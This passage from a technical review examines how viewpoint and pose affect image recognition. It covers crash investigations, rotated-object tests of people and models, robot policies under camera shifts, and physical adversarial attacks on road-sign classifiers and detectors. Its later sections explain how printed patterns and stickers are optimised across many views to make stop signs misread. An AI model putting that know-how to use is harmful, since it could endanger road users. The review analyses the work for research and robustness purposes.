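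The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, also examined the crash and closed its evaluation without identifying a defect. Consumer Watchdog's *U.S. Ends Probe Of Fatal Tesla Crash; No Recall* quotes NHTSA as saying that emergency braking systems up to model year 2016 were meant to prevent rear-end collisions and were "not designed to reliably perform in all crash modes, including crossing-path collisions". Green Car Reports quotes NHTSA's caveat that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists.

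These findings make viewpoint a doubtful explanation. People often photograph trucks from the side, so a side view of a trailer is close to canonical for an image classifier. It was unusual only for a braking system built to detect the backs of vehicles. iDrop News' *Investigation Finds Tesla's Autopilot, Safety Features not at Fault for Fatal Crash* attributes to Tesla the theory that the system could not tell the white trailer from the bright sky behind it. If so, the problem was low contrast rather than viewpoint, and a white trailer seen from behind might have been just as hard to detect.

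The second accident is a better candidate. On 1 June 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a truck lying on its side on a motorway in Taiwan. According to news reports, the driver told police that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Drivers rarely see a truck's roof straight ahead, much as they rarely see overturned buses like those in the pose studies.

But the roadside camera footage, from which most people know of the crash, cannot show what the car's software detected. The truck was also stationary. A system that had trouble with stationary obstacles would have hit it whether the truck was upright or overturned, and so would a system that detected the truck but braked too late.

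This evidence is not enough to attribute either crash to viewpoint. Doing so would require the car's recorded detections and a test of the same kind of truck in its usual position, at the same speed and in the same light. Even then, a wrong label might not be the cause. A car that mistakes an overturned truck for a bus can still stop, so detecting an obstacle at all matters most.

Accident reports can't provide a failure rate either. If a car mislabels an umbrella on the pavement, or mislabels a truck but brakes anyway, there is usually no accident. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many overturned or crossing trucks similar cars encountered without crashing. The NTSB included this lack of data in its investigation, which covered "safety metrics and exposure data for automated vehicles". Accident reports can show how a recognition error combines with an inattentive driver, a braking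 system's limits and another driver's mistake, none of which appears in a test on photographs.

### The methods side by side

The table also includes the web photographs and video frames from pose studies, which researchers selected in much the same way as ImageNet-A.

| Collection method | Selection rule | What it measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken to instructions, as in ObjectNet | Random object rotation, viewpoint and room, whatever a model's output | Failure rate under the chosen conditions | Only movable household objects, in poses that may be rare in daily life |
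| Photographs filtered against a model, as in ImageNet-A | Keep clear photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong | Whether other models share ResNet-50's failures | Error rate of 100% for the filtering models, and no failures that are unique to other models |
| Web photographs and video frames in pose studies | Keep examples that Inception-v3 gets wrong | Whether real failures exist | Unknown number of successes left out |
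| Photographs sorted by type of change, as in OOD-CV | Keep photographs that differ from the training set in one respect | Loss of accuracy for each type of change | Other differences that the sorting missed |
| Accident reports | An accident serious enough to investigate | How errors and other causes combine in use | No record of harmless errors or successes, and several possible causes per accident |

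## Rotated-object tests of people, newer models and retrained models

Strictly, a wrong label is a pose failure only if a person can still name the object in the same picture, but few studies of rotated objects have tested people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues gave 24 people and 12 models the same renders and asked them to pick each object's name. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time were right 98.9% of the time. The best vision-only network scored 70.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, scored 97.7%.

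### People and models on the same renders

Ollikka and colleagues downloaded 3D models of objects from 51 ImageNet classes. They chose objects that had a clear upright pose and looked different from different sides. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 (EfficientNet from here on) also had to label each object correctly when it was upright. This classifier had done best in an earlier comparison of classifiers on rotated objects.

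They then rendered every object in 180 random rotations, with no background. For each object, they picked one pose that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet got all 180 right for six objects, so the final set had 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated and labelled correctly, and 45 rotated and labelled incorrectly.

Each picture came with two names to choose from, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly. For a rotated stretcher, the names were "stretcher" and "matchstick".

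Half of the observers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. Flickering coloured squares immediately followed for half a second to interrupt any further processing of the picture. No observer saw the same object in more than one pose. Every observer later answered the questions about the same pictures with no time limit, taking two seconds on average. Having already glimpsed the pictures could have helped them, but Ollikka and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible because the task is so easy without a time limit.

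| Viewer | Correct on upright objects | Correct on rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
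| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The look of the renders cannot explain the vision-only networks' drop, because those networks scored 91% to 100% on objects turned by only ten degrees. The set has fewer than 100 rotated pictures, so a single answer changes a model's score by about one percentage point, and the gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and people is too small to be meaningful.

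It is unclear why the two Gemini models did so well. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that they may have trained on more pictures or on more rotated objects, or that they can check each offered name against the picture. They also warn that the 3D models were available online, so Gemini's training data may have included them. Rewording the question also changed the scores slightly. On the pictures that EfficientNet got wrong, it lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

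### Selected poses and two-name questions

Almost half of the rotated pictures were in the set because EfficientNet had misidentified them. This puts other networks at a disadvantage, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The five vision-only networks averaged 54.2% on the poses that EfficientNet got wrong and 80.0% on the poses it got right. People did about equally well on both groups of poses.

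Ollikka and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the poses that EfficientNet got right. People were nearly perfect on these, while SWAG, the best of the five networks, scored 82%. This half of the set is not a random sample either, but the selection probably favours the networks, since a pose that one network gets right is likely to be easier for the others. Choosing hard pictures does not fully explain the gap between people and vision-only networks.

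Choosing between two names is much easier than naming an object unaided, partly because a guess is right half the time. If a viewer recognises a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad k = 2s - 1.$$

By this formula, the vision-only networks' average of 67.1% corresponds to recognising about 34% of the rotated objects. GPT-4o's 84.8% corresponds to about 70%, and people's 98.9% to about 98%.

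These conversions are rough because guesses are rarely split evenly between the two names. The wrong names came from a neural network's mistakes, so other networks probably chose them more often than they would have chosen random names. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, perhaps partly because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong.

People have an offsetting advantage when choosing between two labels. Someone who can't tell what a picture shows can look again with "stretcher" and "matchstick" in mind and see that the shape rules out a matchstick. A vision-language model might do something similar, but a vision-only network just compares two scores that it would have computed anyway.

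The 98.9% therefore shows that people can tell these objects from things they are likely to be confused with. Nobody had to name an object without help, so some of the pictures might still fail the strict definition's naming requirement.

### What the short exposures suggest

Cutting the viewing time to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by 8 percentage points on upright objects and 29 on rotated ones. People evidently need more time to recognize objects in unusual poses.

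According to research that Ollikka and colleagues cite, visual signals mostly travel forward through the brain for roughly the first 80 milliseconds. Later areas then start sending signals back to earlier ones, which is called recurrent processing. A mask after 40 milliseconds probably disrupts this second phase. The vision-only networks have no such phase, since each picture passes through their layers only once. People who got only a glimpse scored 69.8% on rotated objects and these networks scored 67.1%, but similar scores are not enough to show that the two groups see in much the same way.

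The networks and people made different errors, however. Ollikka and colleagues measured how often two viewers succeeded or failed on the same pictures, using Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement by chance. The networks agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds. For example, all the networks chose "matchstick" for the stretcher, while most people got it right. Some pictures of a jellyfish were hard for people but easy for the networks, perhaps because a jellyfish is shaped roughly like a lampshade but has a distinctive pattern.

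Ollikka and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. They base this interpretation on a few pictures and acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure independently.

The experiment shows that extra viewing time helps people recognize rotated objects. Recurrent processing may explain this, but a longer look may also simply let the brain gather more evidence from a noisy signal. The result makes recurrence reasonable to try in vision models, but it does not show that adding recurrence would fix their errors.

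### What larger training sets bought

EfficientNet was selected based on a larger comparison, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022). Abbas and Deny tested 38 classifiers on renders of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a table lamp. They rotated each object in two-degree steps about one axis at a time against three backgrounds, producing 27,540 pictures. They kept only objects that ResNet-50 labelled correctly in at least 90% of nearly upright views.

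Turning the objects more than ten degrees lowered accuracy by an average of 29.5 percentage points. The drop ranged from 14.5 points for EfficientNet to 45.5 for the most sensitive network. Accuracy was lowest when an object was turned 90 degrees, rather than when it was upside down.

The 14.5% is a drop in accuracy under rotations about a single axis, but Ollikka and colleagues later cite it as the share of random poses on which EfficientNet fails. When Abbas and Deny drew all three angles at random, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points, depending on the network. EfficientNet therefore probably fails on more than 20% of fully random rotations.

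If EfficientNet fails on a fifth of random poses, the five vision-only networks would score about $0.8 \times 80.0 + 0.2 \times 54.2 = 74.8\%$ on a random set of two-name questions, instead of 67.1%, but people would still score far higher.

Larger training sets appeared to help. Networks trained only on ImageNet's million or so pictures had the lowest accuracy on rotated objects, those trained on a 14-million-picture version did better, and the best had trained on 300 million or more. Abbas and Deny did not vary the amount of data on its own, however, and their own results show that other things matter:

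- SWAG had trained on 3.6 billion pictures but did no better than EfficientNet, which had used 300 million.
- A smaller version of EfficientNet, with 66 million adjustable parameters instead of 480 million, did about as well as many networks with far less training data.
- EfficientNet's training included pictures that a program had rotated and sheared, while SWAG's included only cropped and flipped ones. Rotating a flat picture shows no new side of the object, but it might still have helped.
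- CLIP models had trained on 400 million pictures but did worse than this number would suggest, perhaps because nobody had trained them further on ImageNet's labels.

Abbas and Deny also tested objects that were both rotated and smaller in the picture. For most networks, the chance of labeling such an object correctly was close to the chance for small objects multiplied by the chance for rotated ones. A network that correctly labels 80% of rotated objects and 70% of small ones would get about 56% right on objects that are both. This helps explain the very high error rate in the 2018 pose search, which chose the distance and all three angles at random.

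The effect was much smaller in real video. Abbas and Deny tested networks on about 10,000 frames from the CO3D videos, covering ten classes of object such as benches, toasters and bicycles. They compared the results with those for ordinary photographs of the same classes from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that imitates ImageNet. Accuracy was only 5.2 percentage points lower on the video frames, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs.

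Even the 5.2 points may not be due to viewpoint, because the same networks lost 10.4 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, two collections meant to be alike. On the other hand, people who walk around a bench rarely film it from directly above or below, so the video includes few of the views that caused the most errors in the renders.

### Retraining on more views

If classifiers fail because their training pictures lack unusual views, adding such views should help. Alcorn and colleagues tried this in 2018 by adding renders of misclassified poses to AlexNet's training pictures. The error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on random poses of the objects used for this training, but was still 89.2% on new objects from the same classes.

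The retrained network had mostly learned to recognise particular 3D models. The pose search used one 3D model per class, so AlexNet could learn how one jeep looks from every side without learning what other jeeps look like from below. The Toybox experiments with hand-held objects support this, since extra views of the same objects helped less than extra objects did.

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan et al., 2020) tests whether networks can apply what they learn about an angle from one class to another. This would be useful because collecting pictures of every class from every angle would take enormous effort. Madan and colleagues left some combinations of class and viewpoint out of the training set and tested networks on those. For example, a network might be trained on pictures of cars from the side and from above, but umbrellas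 only from the side, and then tested on umbrellas from above.

The networks had to identify both the object's class and its viewpoint. Sharing layers between the two tasks helped on combinations of class and viewpoint in the training set, but separate networks did significantly better on combinations missing from it. One plausible reason is that shared layers have to keep information about the angle, which may make the class label depend on it. If so, training a classifier to estimate pose as well could make it worse at recognising an umbrella from an angle that the training set lacks.

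*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, which uses objects reconstructed as neural radiance fields. A program searches for a range of viewpoints that the current version of the classifier gets wrong, trains the classifier on them, and repeats the search. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the improvement carried over to objects outside the training set, unlike most of the improvement from 2018. The main reason may be that the 2023 method used more varied objects, about 1,000 in total, with ten from each of 100 classes. But the method takes a lot of computation, around 400 hours on graphics processors to train ResNet-50.

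*Omniview-Tuning* is a method for CLIP and similar models that requires less computation. Ruan and colleagues collected 4.6 million pictures of roughly 100,000 objects in about 1,600 categories. They rendered 24,495 3D models from 100 viewpoints each, producing about 2.4 million of the pictures, and most of the rest are frames from real videos. A vision-language model wrote the captions. When it wasn't given an object's category, its captions sometimes named different objects in different views of the same thing, so the team supplied the right category each time.

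For each object, the method finds the views whose internal representations in the model differ most from those of the other views. It then adjusts the model to bring these outliers closer to the rest. The method changes only some small parts added to the model, which reduces the computation needed and helps preserve the model's existing abilities.

Accuracy on tests of unusual viewpoints rose by 8.9 to 10.2 points on average for three sizes of CLIP. On tests with other changes, such as sketches instead of photographs, it fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The viewpoint tests include the real pose photographs from OOD-CV, but the averages do not show how much accuracy improved on those photographs. All the rendered training views come from the upper hemisphere, so the method may help less with an umbrella seen from below.

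### Vision-language models and real objects

Apart from the CO3D frames and the OOD-CV photographs, all these results come from renders. For *AdvDreamer*, Ruan and colleagues also photographed 12 real traffic and household objects in their natural state, then used their search to generate pictures of each object in poses in which OpenCLIP misidentified it. They put the real objects into those poses and recorded 3,807 frames of video.

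OpenCLIP correctly labelled all the ordinary photographs, none of the generated pictures and 51.3% of the filmed frames, so the failure recurred in about half the frames. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, fell from 83.3% to 33.6%. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap between the generated and filmed results mainly to changes in camera settings and differences between the two kinds of picture.

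This is direct evidence that poses found by a computer search can cause errors on real objects, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the frames show only 12 objects. If the standard deviation of accuracy across objects were 35 percentage points, the standard error of the average would be about 10 points.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with random poses. In the generated ImageNet pictures, random poses alone had lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to 62.6%. Real objects in random poses might therefore have produced many of the same errors.

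Ruan and colleagues combined generated pictures and filmed examples into MM3DTBench, a test of 215 difficult pictures. Most of the 13 vision-language models they tested scored below 50%. GPT-4o was among the best, while Claude 3 scored 30.0%. Because the test contains only hard cases, these scores don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary pictures. They also don't measure accuracy on real objects, because some of the pictures are generated.

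These scores are a poor guide to current models because Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 all date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them. Even in 2024, models varied too widely to support a general claim that vision-language models fail on unusual views. In the test with people, Gemini 1.5 Flash was nearly perfect on rotated objects, while Claude 3 Opus did worse than chance.

In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread with somewhat newer models on a different task. They showed 14 vision-language models a series of pictures from a robot demonstration and one more picture, taken by either the same camera or a different one, and asked how far the robot's task had progressed.

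With a different camera, GPT-5's estimation error rose from 14.6 to 20.5 on the study's scale, but its rank correlation for putting the moments of a task in order was 0.894 from both views. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, the error rose from 16.8 to 30.9 and the correlation fell from 0.839 to 0.507. A model can name every object in both pictures and still do badly on this test, because it also has to work out how the two views relate to each other.

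### Robots that fail when the camera moves

Robots have a similar problem. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on simulated tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the camera's position. According to *DIVA* (2026), the full test has 10,030 variants, 1,599 of which change the camera's position, direction or field of view.

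*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the camera results as a fall in success rates from over 90% to below 30%. That describes three of the ten models, including UniVLA, which dropped from 95.2% to 4.3%. Three others started below 90% and dropped to 4% or less, while the remaining four still succeeded in 58% to 66% of the camera variants.

Some of the difference comes from a second camera. OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, scored 59.7%, while a version with only the outside camera scored 16.8%. The test moves only the outside camera, so the wrist camera still provides a familiar view. Moving the wrist camera can be just as harmful. Heo and colleagues found that shifting it by 3 cm could halve a model's success rate.

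Newer models do better, though camera changes remain difficult. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports a success rate of 69.7% on the camera variants. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 60.9% for its own model and 75.8% for the best competing model. The *ΔWAM* model's success rate across all variants was 87.8%, so camera changes were still one of its weak points.

The problem also occurs on real robots. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm on five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl, with the cameras moved around the robot's base by up to 15 degrees. The table shows results for two existing models, π0 and GR00T N1.7, with and without CamVLA, the method the study introduces. Each figure is an average over 300 attempts.

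| Camera moved by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

An object classifier would rarely confuse a cup with something else because of a 15-degree change from a normal view. The robot has a harder problem. It has to turn what the camera shows into a movement of the arm, and the right conversion depends on where the camera is. If $\Delta p_{\text{camera}}$ is the required movement in the camera's coordinates, the movement in the robot's coordinates is

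$$\Delta p_{\text{robot}} = R\,\Delta p_{\text{camera}},$$

where $R$ is the rotation between the camera and the robot's base. Most models never receive $R$ as an input. They learn it implicitly from training pictures, and what they have learned becomes wrong when somebody moves the camera.

If the hand has to travel 20 cm to a cup and the model still uses the old camera position, a direction error of 15 degrees leaves the hand $2 \times 20 \times \sin 7.5° \approx 5.2$ cm from the cup. A real robot takes new pictures as it moves and may correct some of the error, but the example shows how it can recognise the cup and still miss it. Conversely, a robot that mistakes a cup for a bowl may still pick it up.

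CamVLA addresses this by predicting the movement in the camera's coordinates and estimating $R$ from the picture. On average it raised success rates at every angle, but by about as much with the camera in its usual place as at 15 degrees. With π0, moving the camera from 0 to 15 degrees lowered the success rate by 47.3 points without CamVLA and 49.7 points with it. At 15 degrees, π0 kept 37% of its original success rate with CamVLA, compared with 25% without it, but it remained sensitive to the camera's angle.

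Heo and colleagues instead left the robot's model unchanged and converted each new picture into the view from the original camera. In simulation, with the largest shifts of the outside camera, this raised the success rate of a model called π0.5 from 45.0% to 92.5%. The method requires the positions of both the old and new cameras. The model could still do the tasks when it got a familiar view, but this does not show why it had failed, because a familiar view makes objects easier both to recognise and to locate.

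Success rates therefore cannot show how many of these failures are pose failures. Recording what the arm reaches for would help. A hand that closes 5 cm to the left of the cup suggests an error in locating it, while a hand that picks up the banana instead suggests that the model confused the objects or ignored the instruction. Fei and colleagues found that some models ignore instructions: when the requested object was changed, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, the robots tended to go for the original one, even though the camera had not moved.

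## Attack methods that allow for a change of viewpoint

Camera movement also makes attacks harder. As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign from many distances and angles, so a pattern meant to hide the sign has to work across those views. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether any printed pattern could do this. The teams attacked different kinds of models, designed their patterns for different sets of views and counted success in different ways, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

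### Photographs of printed pictures

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier when printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to make Inception-v3 misclassify them, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a 0–255 scale. People see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

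One method, called "fast", changes every pixel once in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Another makes many small changes to raise the probability of the label that the classifier first scored lowest. The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy for each method on 102 randomly chosen pictures.

| Method | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of plain prints |
|---|---|---|---|
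| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The second, slower method fooled the classifier on almost every file, but printing and photographing the pictures undid most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues measured this with a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial pictures that the classifier gets right after they are printed and photographed. The rate was 72.2% for the slower method and 12.5% for the fast one. They suggest that the slower method relies on subtler patterns, which a camera is more likely to lose.

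This test provides little evidence about the effects of viewpoint. Kurakin and colleagues pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, and software then used markers in the corners to straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures. This removed most of the effect of tilt and distance before the classifier received the image.

### Stop signs at two distances

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested distance directly. Its main target was the object detector YOLO. The researchers altered 100 pictures of stop signs with three methods, printed them at a small size, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The pixel changes were much larger than in the 2016 test, up to 51 out of 255 for two of the methods.

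| Sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65% | 28% |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated small steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (a search for smaller changes) | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, two of the methods roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the plain ones, but it missed 72% of the plain signs at that distance, so a pattern had far fewer detections to prevent.

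A pattern can work better at a greater distance. Lu and colleagues also made coarser patterns against a road-sign classifier. At 0.5 metres, signs with patterns made by the fast method were detected 70% as often as plain signs, but at 1.5 metres they were detected only 23% as often. The comparison used just 30 signs, but it fits their explanation that a pattern works best at one distance and weakens at shorter or longer distances.

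Lu and colleagues then fixed a camera to a car's windscreen, drove towards altered signs several times, and ran YOLO on two frames a second. The detector rarely mislabelled an altered sign. In one case it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and got the others right. They concluded that a car could still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over many frames.

They had much less evidence on angle. When they moved a camera around a poster from about 20 centimetres away, YOLO labelled the altered sign as a toilet from one angle, and they write that angle needs a more comprehensive experiment. They had also designed each pattern for a single picture, so the drive showed only that patterns designed for one view tend to fail from others. It did not test whether an attacker could design one pattern for many views.

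### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method that includes the change of view in the design of the pattern. If $x$ is the object's original surface and $x'$ the altered one, expectation over transformation looks for

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

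Here $t$ is one way of seeing the object, for example from the left, at a certain distance and in dim light. The program draws such views from the distribution $T$, and $t(x')$ is the resulting picture. $P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the classifier assigns to $y^*$, the wrong label the attacker wants. The function $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all views in $T$.

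The program estimates this average because it can't compute it exactly. It renders the object from a batch of random views, works out which small change to the surface would improve the average result, makes that change, and repeats with new views. A change that improves the result from the left but worsens it equally from the right doesn't improve the average.

The logarithm heavily penalises views in which the wrong label gets a very low probability. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.3 from both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.3. But its average logarithm is −2.36, against −1.20 for the second, so the method selects the pattern that works moderately well from both directions.

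Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 3D models of ten objects, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, with 20 randomly chosen wrong labels for each. Inception-v3 gave the intended wrong label in 83.4% of random poses on average, though the rate was much lower for some of the 200 altered models. They then 3D-printed two altered objects and photographed each 100 times while moving around it.

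| Printed object | Intended wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, to be labelled "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, to be labelled "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 correctly classified unaltered prints of the same objects in every photograph, so the patterns caused most of these errors. The test showed that a pattern can cause errors on a real object from many sides, but two objects are too few to establish how often the method would succeed on others.

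In the 2018 pose search, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09% of random poses correctly. In the experiment by Athalye and colleagues, which also allowed any rotation, it labelled unaltered 3D models correctly 68.8% of the time. They kept the camera between 2.5 and 3 units away, whereas the pose search varied depth over 28 units. Their objects also included a baseball and an orange, which look much the same from every side. The comparison isn't controlled, but it adds to the evidence that distance and the choice of objects account for much of the pose search's 97% error rate.

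### Views outside the chosen distribution

Expectation over transformation gives no guarantee for views outside $T$, as Athalye and colleagues state. An object's apparent size changes by a factor of only 1.2 between distances of 2.5 and 3 units, whereas a stop sign grows sixfold in the picture as a car approaches from 30 metres to 5. A pattern designed for the first range might still work over part of the second, but the method does not make that likely.

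An attacker can widen the distribution to cover more kinds of variation, but Athalye and colleagues report that the pattern then generally needs larger visible changes. If the distribution is too wide, no pattern works across all of it.

Even within the distribution of views, a high average success rate can hide a range of angles where the attack fails. A success rate of 82% could mean scattered failures all around the turtle or failure across one sector of about 65 degrees. A classifier with a camera approaching through that sector would identify the turtle correctly nearly every time. Athalye and colleagues tested in simulation on new random views from the same distribution. This gives a fair estimate of the average but doesn't reveal such a range unless someone breaks the results down by angle.

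### Road signs from a moving car

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) also averaged over many views, but they included real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles. They argue that simulated views alone can miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues counter that taking and preparing these photographs may be impractical for many objects, and that the approach doesn't clearly extend from flat signs to 3D shapes.

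The targets were two small road-sign classifiers. The stationary test used photographs of a stop sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the intended wrong label, such as a speed limit, and correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same position. The second condition is a good control for errors that the viewpoint would have caused anyway.

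Against the first classifier, a full poster over the sign and stickers that looked like abstract art both succeeded from all 15 positions. Stickers that looked like graffiti succeeded from ten. They failed from four of the five positions at 5 feet, including the one straight in front of the sign, but from only one of the other ten, so distance seems to have mattered more than angle for the graffiti stickers.

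Against the second classifier, the art stickers succeeded from all seven head-on positions but only five of the eight oblique ones. The sample is small and provides little evidence about steep angles at a distance, because the team tested angles above 15 degrees only at 5 and 10 feet.

In the driving test, the team filmed the sign from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove past it at up to 20 miles an hour, then classified every tenth frame. The poster succeeded in 100% of these frames against the first classifier. The art stickers succeeded in 84.8% against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second.

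The road was straight, so the car's approach tested distance far more than angle. If the sign faced down the road and stood 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, the viewing angle would be about 2 degrees at the start and would pass 15 degrees only in the last 11 metres. At a steady speed, about 85% of the frames would show the sign from within 15 degrees of head-on.

Eykholt and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3 with stickers on two household objects. The model labeled a microwave as a "phone" from nine of ten positions and a coffee mug as a "cash machine" from ten of 14. All four exceptions for the mug were at distances of 24 inches or more. The team tested only two angles, 0 and 15 degrees, so the results don't cover views from above or behind.

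### Classifiers and detectors

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied to the first version of the road-sign study. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on its photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos found altered signs about as well as plain ones. Lu and colleagues published no detection rates and wrote that the effects were too strong to need significance tests.

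The two teams tested different models. Eykholt and colleagues designed their patterns to fool two particular classifiers, and they cut the sign out of each frame by hand before classifying it. Cropping closely around the sign and resizing the image removes much of the effect of distance and slant. Lu and colleagues consider this the most likely reason that the patterns worked over such a wide range of views.

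A detector has to place its own box around the sign, and often does so inaccurately. The usual score for a box is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover, and a common rule accepts any score of at least 0.5. A box of the right size still passes if it is off by 18% of the sign's width and 18% of its height. A pattern therefore has to work even when its position in the box changes between frames. The detector also receives the sign's surroundings and usually more pixels than the road-sign classifiers, whose input images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

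Eykholt and colleagues tested part of this objection by having a program crop the frames at random while keeping most of the sign in the picture. The art stickers then produced the intended label in 70% of cases for one classifier and 60% for the other, compared with 100% and 80% in the stationary test, where the pictures were cropped carefully by hand. Careful cropping helped the attack, but it doesn't explain all of its success, since one classifier still mislabeled 90% of the randomly cropped pictures and the other mislabeled all of them.

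The October result is also limited, as the word "currently" in its title indicates. Patterns designed against one model are often less effective against another, so testing whether a detector can withstand them requires a pattern designed against that detector.

Lu and two of his co-authors, Sibai and Fabry, did this themselves two months later in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They took 60 frames from 12 videos filmed while approaching stop signs and searched for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across all the frames. Three such patterns reliably fooled the detector when digitally inserted into other videos. When printed as signs and filmed from a passing car, two of the three fooled it only occasionally. The third, which looked much less like a normal stop sign, was more effective, though the researchers caution that poor contrast with a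 tree behind it may have helped.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their earlier method to YOLO v2. YOLO v2 considers five boxes in each of 361 grid cells, so the attack has to lower the highest stop-sign probability among 1,805 boxes. They averaged over more views of the sign by simulating changes in its size, position and perspective. The table shows the share of video frames, taken from up to 30 feet away, in which the attack fooled the detector.

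| Attack and detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster, Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

Outdoors, the poster fooled Faster R-CNN, which the team had not designed it against, in fewer than half of the frames. By then, despite what their titles suggest, the two groups agreed that patterns designed for one view mostly fail from others, but that those designed for many views can fool a detector in most frames, at least under the conditions their designers had in mind.

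### Measures that make the same result look different

The attack success rates in these studies cannot be compared directly, because they depend on which errors are counted. The classifier labeled the printed turtle "rifle", as the attack intended, in 82% of the photographs, but it made an error of any kind in 98%. For the baseball, the two figures are 59% and 90%. Counting only the intended label therefore makes an attack look weaker than counting every error, even with the same photographs. Unlike a high success rate, a high destruction rate means that the attack failed.

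The danger of an attack also depends on how the car combines its frames, so the same share of fooled frames can be dangerous or mostly harmless. The poster fools YOLO v2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames. A car that goes by the majority of frames would probably miss the sign, while a car that brakes after a single detection would probably stop. If frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in ten in a row would be only 4%, but the real chance is higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

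### Searching for a range of bad viewpoints

An attacker can also search for adversarial viewpoints of an unaltered object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) does this with a neural radiance field trained on about 100 pictures of the object. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$.

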